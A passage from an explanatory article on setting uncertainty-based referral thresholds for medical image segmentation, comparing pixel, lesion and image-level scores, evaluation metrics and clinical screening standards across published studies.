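| B | 10,200 | 1,800 | 3,400 | 85% | 75% | 94.8% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| C | 11,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 92% | 61% | 92.0% | 0.73 | 0.83 |

From A to B, recall rises by ten percentage points and precision falls by eight. The fall looks large because few pixels are vessel. The 1,600 extra false positives are 1.8% of the 88,000 background pixels. If half the image were vessel and the network made errors at the same rates, precision would be 97% at A and 96% at B.

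The Dice score barely changes between A and B, from 0.79 to 0.80. At the level of pixels, Dice is the same as the F1 score. The F-beta score generalises it:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The Fβ score equals Dice when β = 1. When β = 2 (the F2 score), a missed pixel counts four times as much as a false positive in the denominator, and the score rises from 0.77 at A to 0.83 at B. A β below 1 favours precision.

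It helps to look only at the pixels that the network adds. Going from A to B, it adds 2,800 pixels, of which 1,200 are vessel, so 43% of the additions are right, although precision over all marked pixels is still 75%. The network takes on 1.33 false pixels for every vessel pixel it gains. Whether a score rises depends on how that figure compares with the most false pixels the score will accept for each vessel pixel:

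- accuracy accepts up to 1;
- Dice accepts up to (2 − Dice)/Dice, which is about 1.5 at setting A;
- F2 accepts up to (5 − F2)/F2, which is about 5.5 at setting A.

Accuracy therefore falls and the other two scores rise. A team that chooses Dice has already accepted some loss of precision for recall, probably without discussing it. The limits also loosen as the model gets worse. For a model with a Dice score of 0.5, the score can still rise with up to three false pixels for each vessel pixel gained, while for a nearly perfect model the limit is about one. The harm a false pixel does doesn't depend on how good the model is, so the score alone can't determine how many false pixels to accept.

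At setting C, the network finds 800 more vessel pixels than at B but also marks 3,600 more false ones, or 4.5 for each vessel pixel gained. F2 still rises very slightly, although 39% of the marked pixels are now wrong and Dice has dropped to 0.73. Choosing F2 expresses a preference for recall but doesn't justify it. Justifying it requires evidence of how the added pixels affect the map and what doctors do with the map.

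### The same pixels in different places

The precision, recall, Dice and F2 scores in the table don't depend on where the pixels are. If the vessels in the image are four pixels wide on average, the 12,000 vessel pixels make about 3,000 pixels of length, with about 6,000 pixels of edge. The 1,600 false pixels that separate A from B could be a border one pixel thick along about a quarter of that edge, which few doctors would notice. They could also be 200 separate false spots of eight pixels each. If the task is to find lesions instead of vessels, those are 200 false lesions, and a patient with 20 real ones appears to have 220.

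The 1,200 extra vessel pixels at setting B are just as ambiguous. They could be recovered branches two pixels wide and 600 pixels long in total, a fifth of all the vessel length in the image. Or they could be a slightly better fit along the edges of vessels the network had already found. The case for accepting lower precision depends on the first possibility, which the pixel counts can't confirm.

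High recall over pixels can hide missed lesions. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi et al., 2023) gives an example in which an algorithm misses lesions but has nearly perfect recall over voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. This happens easily when lesions vary in size. If a scan contains one lesion of 5,000 voxels and ten lesions of five voxels each, a model that finds only the large one has a recall of 99% over voxels and 9% over lesions.

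Small spots matter when segmenting the brain lesions left by multiple sclerosis, because doctors track the number of lesions from scan to scan as a sign of disease activity. Suppose a network finds all 20 of a patient's lesions in two yearly scans, but adds five false ones in the first year and nine in the second. The four extra lesions, which could amount to a dozen voxels, raise the count from 25 to 29 and make the disease appear to be progressing when nothing has changed.

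In *Exploring Uncertainty Measures in Deep Networks for Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Detection*, Nair, Precup and colleagues (2018) tested whether an uncertainty threshold removes such errors on this task. They trained on scans from 80% of the 1,064 patients in a clinical trial dataset and tested on 10%. As in the retinal study, they left dropout on, with ten passes per scan. Their system marked a voxel as lesion only if its probability was above one cut-off and its uncertainty was below another. They also combined the voxel scores into one score per lesion and excluded the most uncertain lesions.

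Excluding the most uncertain 2% of lesions improved results on the rest, but the effect depended on lesion size. It helped with small lesions (3 to 10 voxels, or 9 to 30 cubic millimetres in this dataset), which made up 40% of the total. The network made many errors on these, so excluding the uncertain ones removed many mistakes. Performance got slightly worse on medium and large lesions, because the network made few errors there and the threshold mostly removed correct detections.

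In Seedat's retinal study, a higher τ was acceptable because a little lost precision seemed harmless, whereas in Nair and colleagues' multiple sclerosis study, a stricter uncertainty threshold was useful because it removed false small lesions. Nair and colleagues applied the same cut-off to lesions of all sizes, which improved results on small lesions but worsened them on larger ones. A hospital could avoid that loss by applying the cut-off only to small lesions.

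What happens to the excluded lesions also matters. The paper's images show real lesions turning into misses as the threshold tightens. Deleting uncertain lesions raises precision but lowers recall. If the system sends them to a radiologist instead, the real ones can still be counted, but reviewing them takes the radiologist's time.

Recall in the retinal study needs the same caution as the 96% in the cohort of 1,000 patients, because Seedat measured it after removing the uncertain cases. Suppose τ removes the 2,000 most uncertain vessel pixels at setting A, mostly on thin branches, and the network had found 800 of them. Recall on the remaining pixels rises from 75% to 82%, but if nobody reviews the removed pixels, the map is worse than before because it loses the 800 that the network had found.

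### When extra area does harm

A halo of extra area in the segmentation is harmless around a vessel but dangerous in radiotherapy. The outline of a tumour determines where the beam delivers its dose, so healthy tissue inside the halo receives a dose meant for cancer.

A spherical tumour with a radius of 20 mm has a volume of 33.5 cm³. If the outline is 2 mm too wide all the way round, its volume is 44.6 cm³, and it includes 11 cm³ of healthy tissue. Recall is 100% and precision is 75%, the same precision as setting B for the vessels. Dice is 0.86 and F2 is 0.94, so a team that selected models by F2 would rate this outline highly. Whether it is acceptable for the patient depends on what the 11 cm³ contains. Including fat is very different from including spinal cord, but no score based on counting voxels distinguishes them.

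In radiotherapy, an outline 2 mm too narrow is no better than one that is too wide. It leaves out 27% of the tumour, and the untreated part can grow back. Both errors do serious harm, so precision matters no more than recall, and increasing one error to reduce the other is hard to justify. Planners also add their own margin around a tumour to allow for movement, so software that draws the outline too wide adds an unnecessary second margin.

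Extra area also does harm when the patient has no disease. Biswas and colleagues measured this in PET/CT, which combines a scan of how tissue takes up a radioactive tracer with an ordinary CT scan. They averaged five networks to outline lesions and used the disagreement between them as an uncertainty map. They then trained a second group of networks on both the scans and this map. The second group favored recall, as these results from 321 test scans show.

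| Measure | Scans only | Scans plus uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
| Dice, 207 patients with cancer (0–100) | 62.0 | 61.7 |
| Missed lesion volume, patients with cancer | 13.6 | 9.3 |
| False lesion volume, patients with cancer | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| False lesion volume, 114 patients without disease | 12.3 | 21.1 |

The two groups of networks have practically equal Dice scores. In patients with cancer, the second group misses about a third less lesion volume but marks more than twice as much false-positive volume. In patients without disease, its false-positive volume is 72% higher. The Dice scores don't reflect this increase because Biswas and colleagues calculated them only for patients with cancer.

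These averages give a rough estimate of how bad a miss must be, relative to falsely marking the same volume, for the second group to be preferable. Among patients with cancer, the second group adds 2.8 units of false volume and recovers 4.3 units of lesion on average, so it is preferable even if a miss is only two thirds as bad. Over all 321 patients, it adds about 1,580 units of false volume and recovers about 890 units of lesion in total, so a miss must be at least 1.8 times as bad. If nine in ten patients had no disease, a miss would have to be about 19 times as bad.

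Whether a task can accept lower precision depends partly on how much disease the patient already has. One more false spot may not change the treatment of a patient with dozens of known metastases, but in a patient with none, the first false spot changes the diagnosis from no cancer to cancer. Volume is a poor measure of harm for patients without metastases, because even a small false lesion can lead to more scans or a biopsy.

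Biswas and colleagues trained a small additional network to pick, for each PET scan, whichever group of networks was likely to give the better Dice score. Dice rose to 63.1, with a missed volume of 11.6 and a false volume of 2.9 in patients with cancer. The dataset used two tracers, one for prostate cancer and one for several other cancers. For the second tracer, the results matched those of the cautious networks exactly, so the selector had apparently learned to pick the cautious group for that tracer and the generous group for the other.

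That gave a good average but a bad result for 12 disease-free men scanned with the prostate tracer. Their false volume was 85.1, the same as with the generous networks and well above the 62.0 with the cautious ones. Training a selector on Dice does not teach it to limit false volume in patients without lesions. Biswas and colleagues had also excluded from its training any case where the two groups' Dice scores differed by less than 0.01.

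### Choosing a measure that fits the task

When a team sweeps τ to find where performance starts to drop, the choice of performance measure matters as much as the threshold. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2022) gives systematic guidance on choosing a measure. An international consortium of more than 70 experts in imaging, statistics and medicine agreed on its recommendations through repeated surveys and workshops. Users answer questions about their task, such as whether exact boundaries matter, whether the structures are small or tubular, and whether one kind of error is worse than the other. Their answers determine which measures the framework recommends.

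*Metrics Reloaded* recommends Dice or a closely related overlap score as the default for segmentation. If false positives and misses are not equally bad, it recommends F-beta, with the user setting β to reflect which error is worse. For tubular structures such as vessels, it suggests using the centreline Dice score instead of the ordinary one or alongside it. It usually adds a measure of how far the predicted boundary is from the true one, because overlap scores are insensitive to shape.

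Centreline Dice most closely matches the argument for tolerating false vessel pixels. It reduces each vessel to a line along its middle, then measures how much of the true line lies inside the predicted vessels (centreline recall) and how much of the predicted line lies inside the true ones. A thin halo of false pixels around a vessel doesn't lower the score, because the predicted line stays inside the true vessel, but a missed branch lowers centreline recall in proportion to its length. In the example image, recovering 600 pixels' length of thin branches raises centreline recall by 20 percentage points, twice the rise in ordinary recall. A team could use this measure to check whether the lower precision of B is justified, since centreline recall would barely change if the extra pixels at B only improved the fit at vessel edges.

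Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend treating the task as detection when structures are only a few pixels across, and give multiple sclerosis lesions as an example. Detection means matching predicted lesions to real ones and counting hits, misses and false alarms. Under this method, 200 false eight-pixel spots count as 200 errors, while a halo of false-positive pixels around a real lesion usually doesn't count as an error.

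Their example of a task that needs exact boundaries is radiotherapy planning, where the treatment must destroy the tumour and spare healthy tissue. Such a task needs a boundary measure as well as Dice. In the tumour example, Dice is 0.86 for the wide outline and 0.84 for the narrow one, but both boundaries are off by 2 mm everywhere. A clinician can compare a 2 mm error with what the treatment plan allows much more easily than a Dice score.

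In liver surgery, the surgeon needs to know how much liver will remain after the operation, so Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend adding a measure of volume. An outline that is too large in one place and too small in another can have an accurate volume but a poor Dice score. An outline that is too large everywhere makes the remaining liver look larger than it is, which could make an operation seem safer than it is, so lower precision is more dangerous than lower recall here.

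They also advise calculating the score for each image and then averaging, because pixels from the same image are not independent. Pooling all pixels gives the most influence to images with many vessels or large tumours, so a threshold chosen this way can look safe but perform badly on patients with small lesions.

This guidance supports part of Seedat's reasoning in the retinal study. Vessels are tubular and a slightly wide outline usually matters little, so a preference for recall is defensible. However, the study measured accuracy, precision, recall and AUROC over pixels, none of which distinguishes a lost branch from an outline that is slightly too thin, so the flat curves up to 0.6 don't show whether the network kept the thin branches. Accuracy is especially uninformative here, since an empty map would score 88% on an image that is 12% vessel. The preference for recall also depends on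 what the map is for. A slightly wide outline is a serious error if a doctor wants to measure vessel width, because one extra pixel on each side makes a four-pixel vessel look 50% wider.

### The thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7

Rajaraman, Zamzmi and colleagues (2022) followed the same procedure in *Uncertainty Quantification in Segmenting Tuberculosis-Consistent Findings in Frontal Chest X-rays* and arrived at a threshold τ of 0.7. They trained a U-Net to outline signs of tuberculosis, used 30 dropout passes, and varied τ from 0.1 to 0.9. Accuracy, precision, Dice and three other measures stayed roughly level up to 0.7 and fell beyond it. This was true whether they measured uncertainty by the variance between passes, an estimate of noise in the data, or the sum of the two.

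The sweep did not measure recall. A missed patch of tuberculosis can leave an infectious patient untreated, so recall matters most if the system is for screening. Precision stayed level in the study, so there was no drop to justify.

They had already settled much of the balance between the two errors during training. Their loss function, the formula that a network tries to minimise as it learns, has a parameter that sets the relative weight of false and missed pixels. They fixed it at 0.7 after trying several values. As printed, the formula gives false pixels a weight of 0.7 and missed ones 0.3, which favours precision. A team that only adjusts τ afterwards starts with a preference like this already built in, whether or not it suits the clinic.

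The two studies are not enough evidence that a value between 0.6 and 0.7 is generally suitable for segmentation. The tuberculosis model was tested on only 33 X-rays and reached a Dice score of about 0.54. The 95% interval for its average precision, a summary of precision over all levels of recall, ran from 0.40 to 0.74. With so few images, a small dip between two neighbouring values of τ could easily be chance.

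The retinal study's 100 test patches came from only 20 photographs, so they provide less information than patches from 100 separate patients would. Seedat also chose τ and reported performance on the same patches, which tends to make the chosen value look better than it would on new images.

Neither paper reports how many cases go to a clinician at the chosen threshold, so the benefit of the extra automation is unknown. If performance is the same at 0.1 and 0.6, and 0.6 means fewer referrals, then 0.6 is better however errors and referrals are weighed. Choosing between 0.6 and 0.7 is harder because it means weighing a small loss in performance against an unknown reduction in referrals. The possible fall in precision in the retinal study raises the same question at thresholds below 0.6.

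Both papers say that the threshold should depend on the task and consider clinical or expert guidance, but neither uses any. Seedat did not get an ophthalmologist's estimate of how much of a vessel map can be wrong before it misleads a diagnosis, and the paper cites no standard for it.

A τ of 0.6 also has no fixed meaning outside the model that produced it, because it is a proportion of that model's maximum variance between passes. If the maximum is 0.05 in one network and 0.20 in another, a τ of 0.6 means a variance of 0.03 in the first and 0.12 in the second. A pixel with a variance of 0.04 is then too uncertain for the first network but acceptable for the second. Changing the dropout rate or the number of passes can also shift the maximum.

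The problem also arises within a single model, because Seedat defines the maximum per case. If the maximum variance is 0.01 in an easy image and 0.10 in a hard one, τ is 0.006 in the first and 0.06 in the second. The system then flags a pixel with a variance of 0.008 in the easy image but accepts one with a variance of 0.05 in the hard image. Every image also has at least one pixel at its own maximum, so a relative threshold flags something in every image and can't decide which patients to refer without a further rule for turning the uncertainty map into a referral.

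A team can avoid the problem by setting τ as an absolute variance, or as a percentile of the scores in a separate set of images. If it reports τ with the referral rate and a measure suited to the task, others can repeat the sweep on their own model and see where the curve turns, instead of copying 0.6 without its scale.

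## Should the threshold apply to pixels, lesions or whole images?

Seedat's threshold marks uncertain pixels but doesn't specify who should review them. Clinicians read images or judge findings, and can't assess one pixel without seeing the vessel or lesion around it. Borges, Pacheco and Silva (2024) point out in *Soft Dice Confidence* that if a system accepts only some of an image's pixels, a specialist probably still has to look at the whole image to complete the outline. Accepting 90% of the pixels therefore doesn't reduce the specialist's work by 90%.

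A hospital can turn a map of pixel uncertainty into something a clinician can act on in three ways.

| What the system refers | What the clinician does | What the hospital loses |
|---|---|---|
| Regions of uncertain pixels | Checks the marked areas | Most of the time saving, because the clinician opens every image |
| Single lesions | Confirms or deletes each uncertain lesion | Any check on missed lesions, which have no score |
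| Whole images | Reads the image and redraws the outline | The correct parts of the outline, and any hint of where the problem is |

If a clinician opens every image anyway, region or lesion scores can show where to look first. The system needs one score per image if the aim is to leave some images unread.

### Three rules for pixels

In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) compared three pixel rules on the task that Seedat studied, outlining blood vessels in retinal photographs. Maganti used 40 photographs from the public DRIVE dataset: 16 to train a U-Net, 4 to choose thresholds and 20 for testing.

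Each pixel has a predicted probability p of being vessel and an uncertainty score u, computed by one of two methods. The first method used 30 dropout passes and set u to the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which measures only how much the passes disagree. The second used test-time augmentation with six versions of the photograph (the original, two flips and three rotations) and set u to the variance of the six predictions.

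The three rules are:

- **Global threshold:** refer the pixel if u > τ, with the same τ for every image.
- **Per-image percentile:** refer the pixel if u is above the α-th percentile of the scores in its own image. With α = 75, the system refers the most uncertain 25% of each image.
- **Boundary-weighted score:** refer the pixel if s > τ, where s = u × (1 − c) and c = 2 × |p − 0.5|. The factor 1 − c is 1 when p is 0.5, the decision threshold, and 0 when p is 0 or 1.

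Maganti illustrates the third rule with two pixels that both have u = 0.05. Pixel A has p = 0.52, so c = 0.04 and s = 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.048. Pixel B has p = 0.92, so c = 0.84 and s = 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008. A global threshold on u would refer both pixels or neither, while the weighted score puts A well ahead of B in the queue. That makes sense because a small change in the prediction would flip A from vessel to background but would not flip B.

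The weighting assumes a decision threshold of 0.5. If a team lowers the decision threshold to 0.3 to find more thin vessels, the borderline predictions are those near 0.3, so the formula should measure distance from 0.3.

### What the pixel rules achieved

Before referral, the network was wrong on 6.6% of pixels with dropout and 6.4% with test-time augmentation. Maganti reports how much this error rate fell among the retained pixels. The last column of the table shows how many of the errors were in the referred pixels, calculated from the reported results.

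| Uncertainty method | Rule | Pixels referred | Error rate on the rest | Fall in error rate | Share of all errors referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Global | 33.4% | 4.8% | 26.5% | 51% |
| Dropout | Percentile | 25.0% | 3.8% | 42.4% | 57% |
| Dropout | Boundary-weighted | 10.9% | 3.4% | 48.8% | 54% |
| Augmentation | Global | 13.2% | 2.9% | 55.1% | 61% |
| Augmentation | Percentile | 25.0% | 1.3% | 79.5% | 85% |
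| Augmentation | Boundary-weighted | 12.1% | 2.9% | 55.1% | 60% |

With dropout, boundary weighting referred a third as many pixels as the global rule and still caught slightly more errors. With test-time augmentation, the two rules did equally well and referred similar shares of pixels, 12.1% with boundary weighting and 13.2% with the global rule.

Each image has 262,144 pixels (512 × 512). With test-time augmentation, the percentile rule refers 65,536 of them, of which about 14,200 are wrong. The boundary-weighted rule refers 31,700, of which about 10,100 are wrong. The percentile rule therefore refers about eight more pixels for each additional error it catches.

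A rule that refers 25% of the pixels covers an area about twice as large as all the vessels together. Uncertainty from test-time augmentation is concentrated along vessel edges and thin tips, so a clinician checking this whole area would probably have to re-examine nearly every vessel. The rule therefore doesn't save 75% of the clinician's time, even though it cuts the error rate by 79.5%.

Maganti set the global threshold by maximising an F1 score for referral, which combines the share of referred pixels that are wrong with the share of wrong pixels that are referred. With test-time augmentation, this F1 was about 0.40 on the test images. Referring one more pixel raises F1 only if that pixel's chance of being wrong is more than half the current F1, or about 20% here. Maximising F1 therefore gives one wrong pixel the same weight as five referrals, but clinicians don't spend their time on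 individual pixels.

Some of Maganti's comparisons also disagree with each other. In the main results, dropout gave a wrong pixel a higher uncertainty than a correct one 72% of the time, against 88% for test-time augmentation. But in a separate analysis of how many passes dropout needs, it scored 84% with the same 30 passes, which would shrink the gap to four points. When both rules referred 20% of pixels, the percentile rule cut the error rate by 61.3% and the global rule cut it by 44.8%. Yet in the main results, the global rule achieved a larger cut of 55.1% while referring only 13.2% of pixels.

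The study used only 20 test images and 4 for setting the thresholds, so the exact percentages would probably change on new photographs. No clinician reviewed the referred pixels, so the study measures how many errors the rules would refer, not how many a reviewer would correct. If the network confidently labels a thin vessel as background, the uncertainty is low, so all three rules tend to keep the pixel and the reviewer doesn't see the error. Boundary weighting lowers the pixel's referral priority further.

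### Easy images, hard images and rescaled probabilities

A percentile rule compares each pixel only with the others in the same image, so it refers the same share of every image. Suppose the network is wrong on 2% of the pixels in an easy photograph and 30% in a hard one. A 25% rule refers 65,536 pixels from each. The easy photograph has about 5,200 wrong pixels, so at least 92% of its referred pixels are correct. The hard one has about 78,600, so even a perfect ranking would leave about 13,000 errors unreferred.

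The fixed share makes the workload predictable, and a camera that raises the uncertainty of every pixel by the same factor doesn't change which pixels are referred. But, as with Seedat's relative threshold, a hospital can't use it to decide which patients need a clinician. A global threshold refers more of a hard image than of an easy one, if scores mean the same thing in both.

Correcting a model's probabilities may not change which pixels are referred if the rule ranks them by uncertainty. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a constant T and converts back. With T = 1.35, the value Maganti fitted for test-time augmentation, 0.95 becomes 0.90 and 0.80 becomes 0.74. Both move towards 0.5, but their order by entropy stays the same, so a rule that refers the most uncertain 25% picks the same pixels. A rule with fixed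 limits can pick different ones. If it refers everything between 0.2 and 0.8, a pixel at 0.85 moves to 0.78 and is now referred.

The argument doesn't cover scores that measure the spread between passes if engineers rescale each pass before comparing them. Suppose two passes give 0.50 and 0.70 for one pixel and 0.90 and 0.99 for another, so the first pixel has the larger spread. Rescaling with T = 2 changes the predictions to 0.50 and 0.60 for the first pixel and 0.75 and 0.91 for the second, which gives the second pixel the larger spread.

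In Maganti's experiments, temperature scaling left the ranking of errors unchanged and didn't improve referral. It also slightly worsened calibration, which was already good.

### The retinal model on other photographs

Maganti then ran the DRIVE model, without retraining, on two other public sets: 20 photographs from STARE and 28 photographs of children's eyes from CHASE_DB1. Dice fell from 0.791 on DRIVE to 0.727 on STARE and 0.726 on CHASE_DB1. The uncertainty score ranked a wrong pixel above a correct one 85% of the time on DRIVE and STARE, and 84% on CHASE_DB1. The ranking worked about as well on the new photographs, but these figures don't show whether the thresholds did, because they include neither the referral rate nor the fall in errors on those photographs.

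Artificial damage to the images did more harm. With mild noise and blur, Dice fell from 0.764 to 0.517, and the percentile rule cut the error rate by only 7.9%, down from 45.6%. The rule still referred its fixed share of every image, so staff could not have noticed the problem from their workload. Maganti advises hospitals to check the ranking on a small set of labelled images and to refer whole images instead of pixels if it drops below about 70%.

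### Scores for single lesions

For diseases such as multiple sclerosis, where doctors count lesions, the natural unit is the lesion. The system groups touching voxels that it has marked as lesion and combines their uncertainties into one score, usually in one of two ways:

- the mean of the voxel uncertainties;
- the log-sum, which adds up their logarithms and is the score that Nair and colleagues used.

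The log-sum depends heavily on lesion size. If every voxel in two lesions has an uncertainty of 0.5, a lesion of 5 voxels scores 5 × ln 0.5 = −3.5 and one of 100 voxels scores −69, so the smaller lesion ranks as far more uncertain.

Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Voxel Prediction Uncertainty*, measured this effect on 83 brain scans from people with multiple sclerosis. The rank correlation between log-sum uncertainty and lesion size was between −0.97 and −0.99, so a threshold on the log-sum is practically a size limit. For mean uncertainty, the correlation was about −0.43. They also trained a small additional network to predict whether a lesion was false from its voxels and their uncertainties. On a scale where 100% means that the score removes every false lesion before any real one, this network reached 87.3%, the mean and log-sum about 83–84%, and lesion size alone 80.3%.

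An uncertainty score for each lesion may also not be the best evidence that a detected lesion is a false positive. Bhat, Pluim and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of uncertainty estimation techniques on false-positive reduction in liver lesion detection*, trained a classifier to remove false-positive liver lesions, and it improved detection on both MRI and CT. Shape features were important to the classifier, but features measuring the network's uncertainty contributed little.

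Voxel uncertainty is also highest along lesion borders, where the question is how far a lesion extends and not whether it exists. Molchanova, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Novel structural-scale uncertainty measures and error retention curves*, therefore ignored the voxel scores and measured whether five networks agreed about each lesion:

uncertainty = 1 − average overlap between the combined outline and each network's own outline

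Overlap here means the volume two outlines share divided by the total volume they cover together. If three of the five networks match the combined outline with an overlap of 0.8 and two find nothing there, the average is 0.48 and the uncertainty is 0.52. On 58 patients, this score identified false lesions best, but mean voxel entropy was nearly as good.

None of these scores can flag a missed lesion, because the system scores only what it has marked.

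Lesion thresholds are also hard to convert into a decision about which patients to refer. The network of Lambert and colleagues marked about 36 real and 20 false lesions per scan. If τ referred each marked lesion independently with a probability of 5%, 94% of scans (1 − 0.95^56) would have at least one referred lesion. Uncertain lesions probably cluster in difficult scans, which would lower this figure, but a threshold that refers few lesions can still refer nearly every scan.

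### How an average hides a small lesion

The simplest way to get one score per image is to average the uncertainty of all its pixels. Suppose two images have 262,144 pixels each. In the first, the network gives every pixel a 0.1% chance of being lesion (entropy 0.0079), except for a spot of 50 pixels where it gives 50% (entropy 0.69). The second image has no such spot, and the network gives every pixel a 0.2% chance (entropy 0.0144).

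The average entropy is 0.0080 for the first image and 0.0144 for the second, which is healthy. The spot adds only 0.0001 to the first image's average, so the system would refer the healthy image first. If the system instead averages entropy within each 10 × 10 patch and uses the highest average, the first image scores about 0.35, provided the spot fits in one patch, and the second still scores 0.0144.

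Averages can also rank large organs as uncertain merely because uncertainty is high along the edges of an outline, and a bigger organ has more edge.

*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging only the pixels above a cut-off can make an image's uncertainty score fall as uncertainty rises. If the cut-off is 0.5 and only one pixel is above it, at 0.60, the score is 0.60. If another pixel then rises from 0.45 to 0.52, it enters the average and the score drops to 0.56. Averaging the top few percent of pixels avoids this, but cropping out empty background then raises the score.

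### Benchmarks of failure detection

Failure detection means finding the images whose outlines are too poor to use. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested methods for this on public scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and Covid-19 lung lesions. Most test sets included scans from other hospitals or scanners, or of types of patient that were rare in training. An image's risk was 1 − Dice, and each method's score was the area under the risk–coverage curve, so lower is better.

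They compared these ways of getting one score from the pixels:

- the average over the whole image;
- the average without a band four pixels wide around the predicted edge;
- the score of the least confident patch;
- a model trained to predict Dice from features of the uncertainty map, or from simpler ones such as the average confidence inside the outline and the number of separate pieces.

They also tested pairwise Dice, which measures confidence by how closely five networks' outlines of the structure agree, without using pixel uncertainty. The system calculates Dice for each of the ten pairs of outlines and averages the results to get the confidence score. The score is close to 1 if the outlines are nearly the same. If they differ a lot, the score is low and the image goes to a clinician.

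Pairwise Dice was the most consistent method across the datasets, and the plain average was usually among the worst. Leaving out the edge or using the least confident patch helped a little, and which worked better depended on the dataset. The trained models usually helped but failed badly on the prostate scans, where they had only 26 training cases.

For kidney tumours and Covid-19 lesions, the area under the curve was more than 0.1 lower with pairwise Dice from five networks than with average entropy from one, so the Dice score of retained images, averaged over all thresholds, was more than 0.1 higher. Some of this gain is due to better outlines from the five networks, not better choices about which images to refer.

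Guarino and colleagues also found the global average to be the worst at detecting failures, on datasets that included medical images, street scenes and crops. The best simple method averaged the most uncertain pixels, taking as many as the predicted structure covers. No method was best everywhere, so a team should compare several on its own images before choosing τ.

A hospital with a single network can't calculate pairwise Dice from one prediction. Borges and colleagues designed a score for this case, the soft Dice confidence:

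confidence = 2 × (sum of p inside the outline) / (sum of p over the whole image + number of pixels in the outline)

Suppose the network outlines 100 pixels with an average probability of 0.9, and the probabilities outside the outline add up to 10. The score is 2 × 90 / (100 + 100) = 0.9. If the average inside is 0.6 and the sum outside is 40, the score falls to 2 × 60 / (100 + 100) = 0.6. The sum outside estimates how many lesion pixels the outline has missed, so a large area of confident background can't hide a poor outline as it does in an average over all pixels.

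Soft Dice confidence came close to a perfect ranking on scans for multiple sclerosis, where lesions fill about 0.1% of the voxels. The area under the risk–coverage curve was 0.418 with average entropy, 0.282 with soft Dice confidence and 0.262 with perfect ranking. On 25 scans from a different source, Borges and colleagues found that the system could keep 16 using soft Dice confidence while matching the average Dice on familiar scans. No threshold on average entropy reached that level.

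Soft Dice confidence alone would make a screening system refer every patient in whom it found no disease. If the network outlines nothing, the sum inside the outline is zero, so the confidence is zero too. A screening service would need a separate test, with its own threshold, for whether disease is present.

Neither soft Dice confidence nor pairwise Dice reliably estimates the true Dice score in every setting. In one of the Covid-19 scans that Zenk and colleagues examined, pairwise Dice differed substantially from the true score. A hospital therefore can't refer images with a confidence score below 0.8 and assume that the rest have a true Dice above 0.8. It has to choose τ using images with reference outlines.

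The right threshold also depends on how failure is defined. In the earlier example, the network finds only the largest of eleven lesions but has a Dice score of 0.995, so a method would score well on these benchmarks for keeping that scan instead of referring it. A clinic that counts lesions should define risk at the lesion level before it chooses τ.

Unless τ is set to refer nearly every image, the system will miss those on which the networks are confidently wrong. In one kidney scan, all five of Zenk and colleagues' networks outlined tissue outside the kidneys. Because the networks agreed, pairwise Dice was high and the system would have kept the outline.

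## How should clinical guidelines and standards enter the choice?

A team that doesn't want to assign a numerical weight to each error can base the referral threshold τ on any of several judgements clinicians have already made. Screening programmes set minimum levels of sensitivity and specificity, specialists measure how closely their readings agree, and clinics decide which mistakes they can't accept before a given action.

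### A minimum performance standard

Leibig and colleagues compared their retinopathy network with two British standards for finding sight-threatening disease. The British Diabetic Association, now Diabetes UK, used to recommend 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The NHS screening programme requires at least 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

Clinicians had graded the 53,576 test photographs from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new vessels grow). For detecting grade 2 (moderate) or worse, the AUROC was 0.927. It rose to 0.938 when the system referred the most uncertain 10% of images, 0.947 at 20% and 0.956 at 30%.

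AUROC covers every possible decision threshold, but a standard applies only to the one in use, so a rough conversion helps to compare them. If the scores of healthy and diseased images form two bell curves of equal width, a system needs an AUROC of about 0.91 to meet the NHS standard of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and about 0.96 to meet the older standard of 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. On that assumption, the network meets the NHS standard without referring any images, but falls just short of the older one even after referring 30% of them. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly. Leibig and colleagues found that they had to refer between 0% and 30% of these images, depending on the standard, the definition of disease and the network. Their networks met both standards without referrals on 1,200 photographs from another collection, Messidor.

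Neither standard is stricter than the other on every measure. A system with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity passes only the NHS standard, and one with 84% sensitivity and 96% specificity passes only the older one. Both could be the same network at different decision thresholds. The team therefore has to choose the standard before it chooses τ. It needs extra referrals only if no decision threshold meets the standard.

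Choosing between the two standards also means weighing missed cases against false alarms. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, a system with exactly 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity misses five more patients than one exactly at the NHS standard of 85% and 80%, but it raises 135 fewer false alarms. The NHS standard is the better choice if a miss is worse than 27 false alarms. If 300 of the 1,000 have the disease, as might happen in an eye clinic, the break-even number falls to seven.

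Guidelines also define where disease begins, which changes whom the system refers. When Leibig and colleagues counted grade 1 (mild) as disease, the most uncertain images were mainly grades 0 and 1. When disease began at grade 2, they were mainly grades 1 and 2. The earlier boundary also made the task harder, with an AUROC of 0.889 that reached 0.908, roughly what the NHS standard requires, only after the system referred 20% of images. But the NHS standard is for sight-threatening disease, so a team that applies it to mild disease is making referrals to meet a requirement that does not apply.

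### Clinicians' own disagreement

Where a task has no agreed minimum, a team can use the level of agreement between clinicians instead. Tumours of the oropharynx, the part of the throat behind the mouth, are among the hardest to outline for radiotherapy. Earlier research found that clinicians' outlines of the same tumour on PET/CT scans had an average Dice score of 0.61. Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2024) used this figure to separate acceptable outlines from poor ones in *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case*.

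Nobody knows the Dice score of a new patient's outline, so they needed an uncertainty value that corresponds to 0.61. They found it in three steps:

1. They used cross-validation on 224 patients to get a Dice score and an uncertainty score for each.
2. They fitted a straight line that predicts uncertainty from Dice.
3. They read off the uncertainty at a Dice score of 0.61 and made that value the referral threshold.

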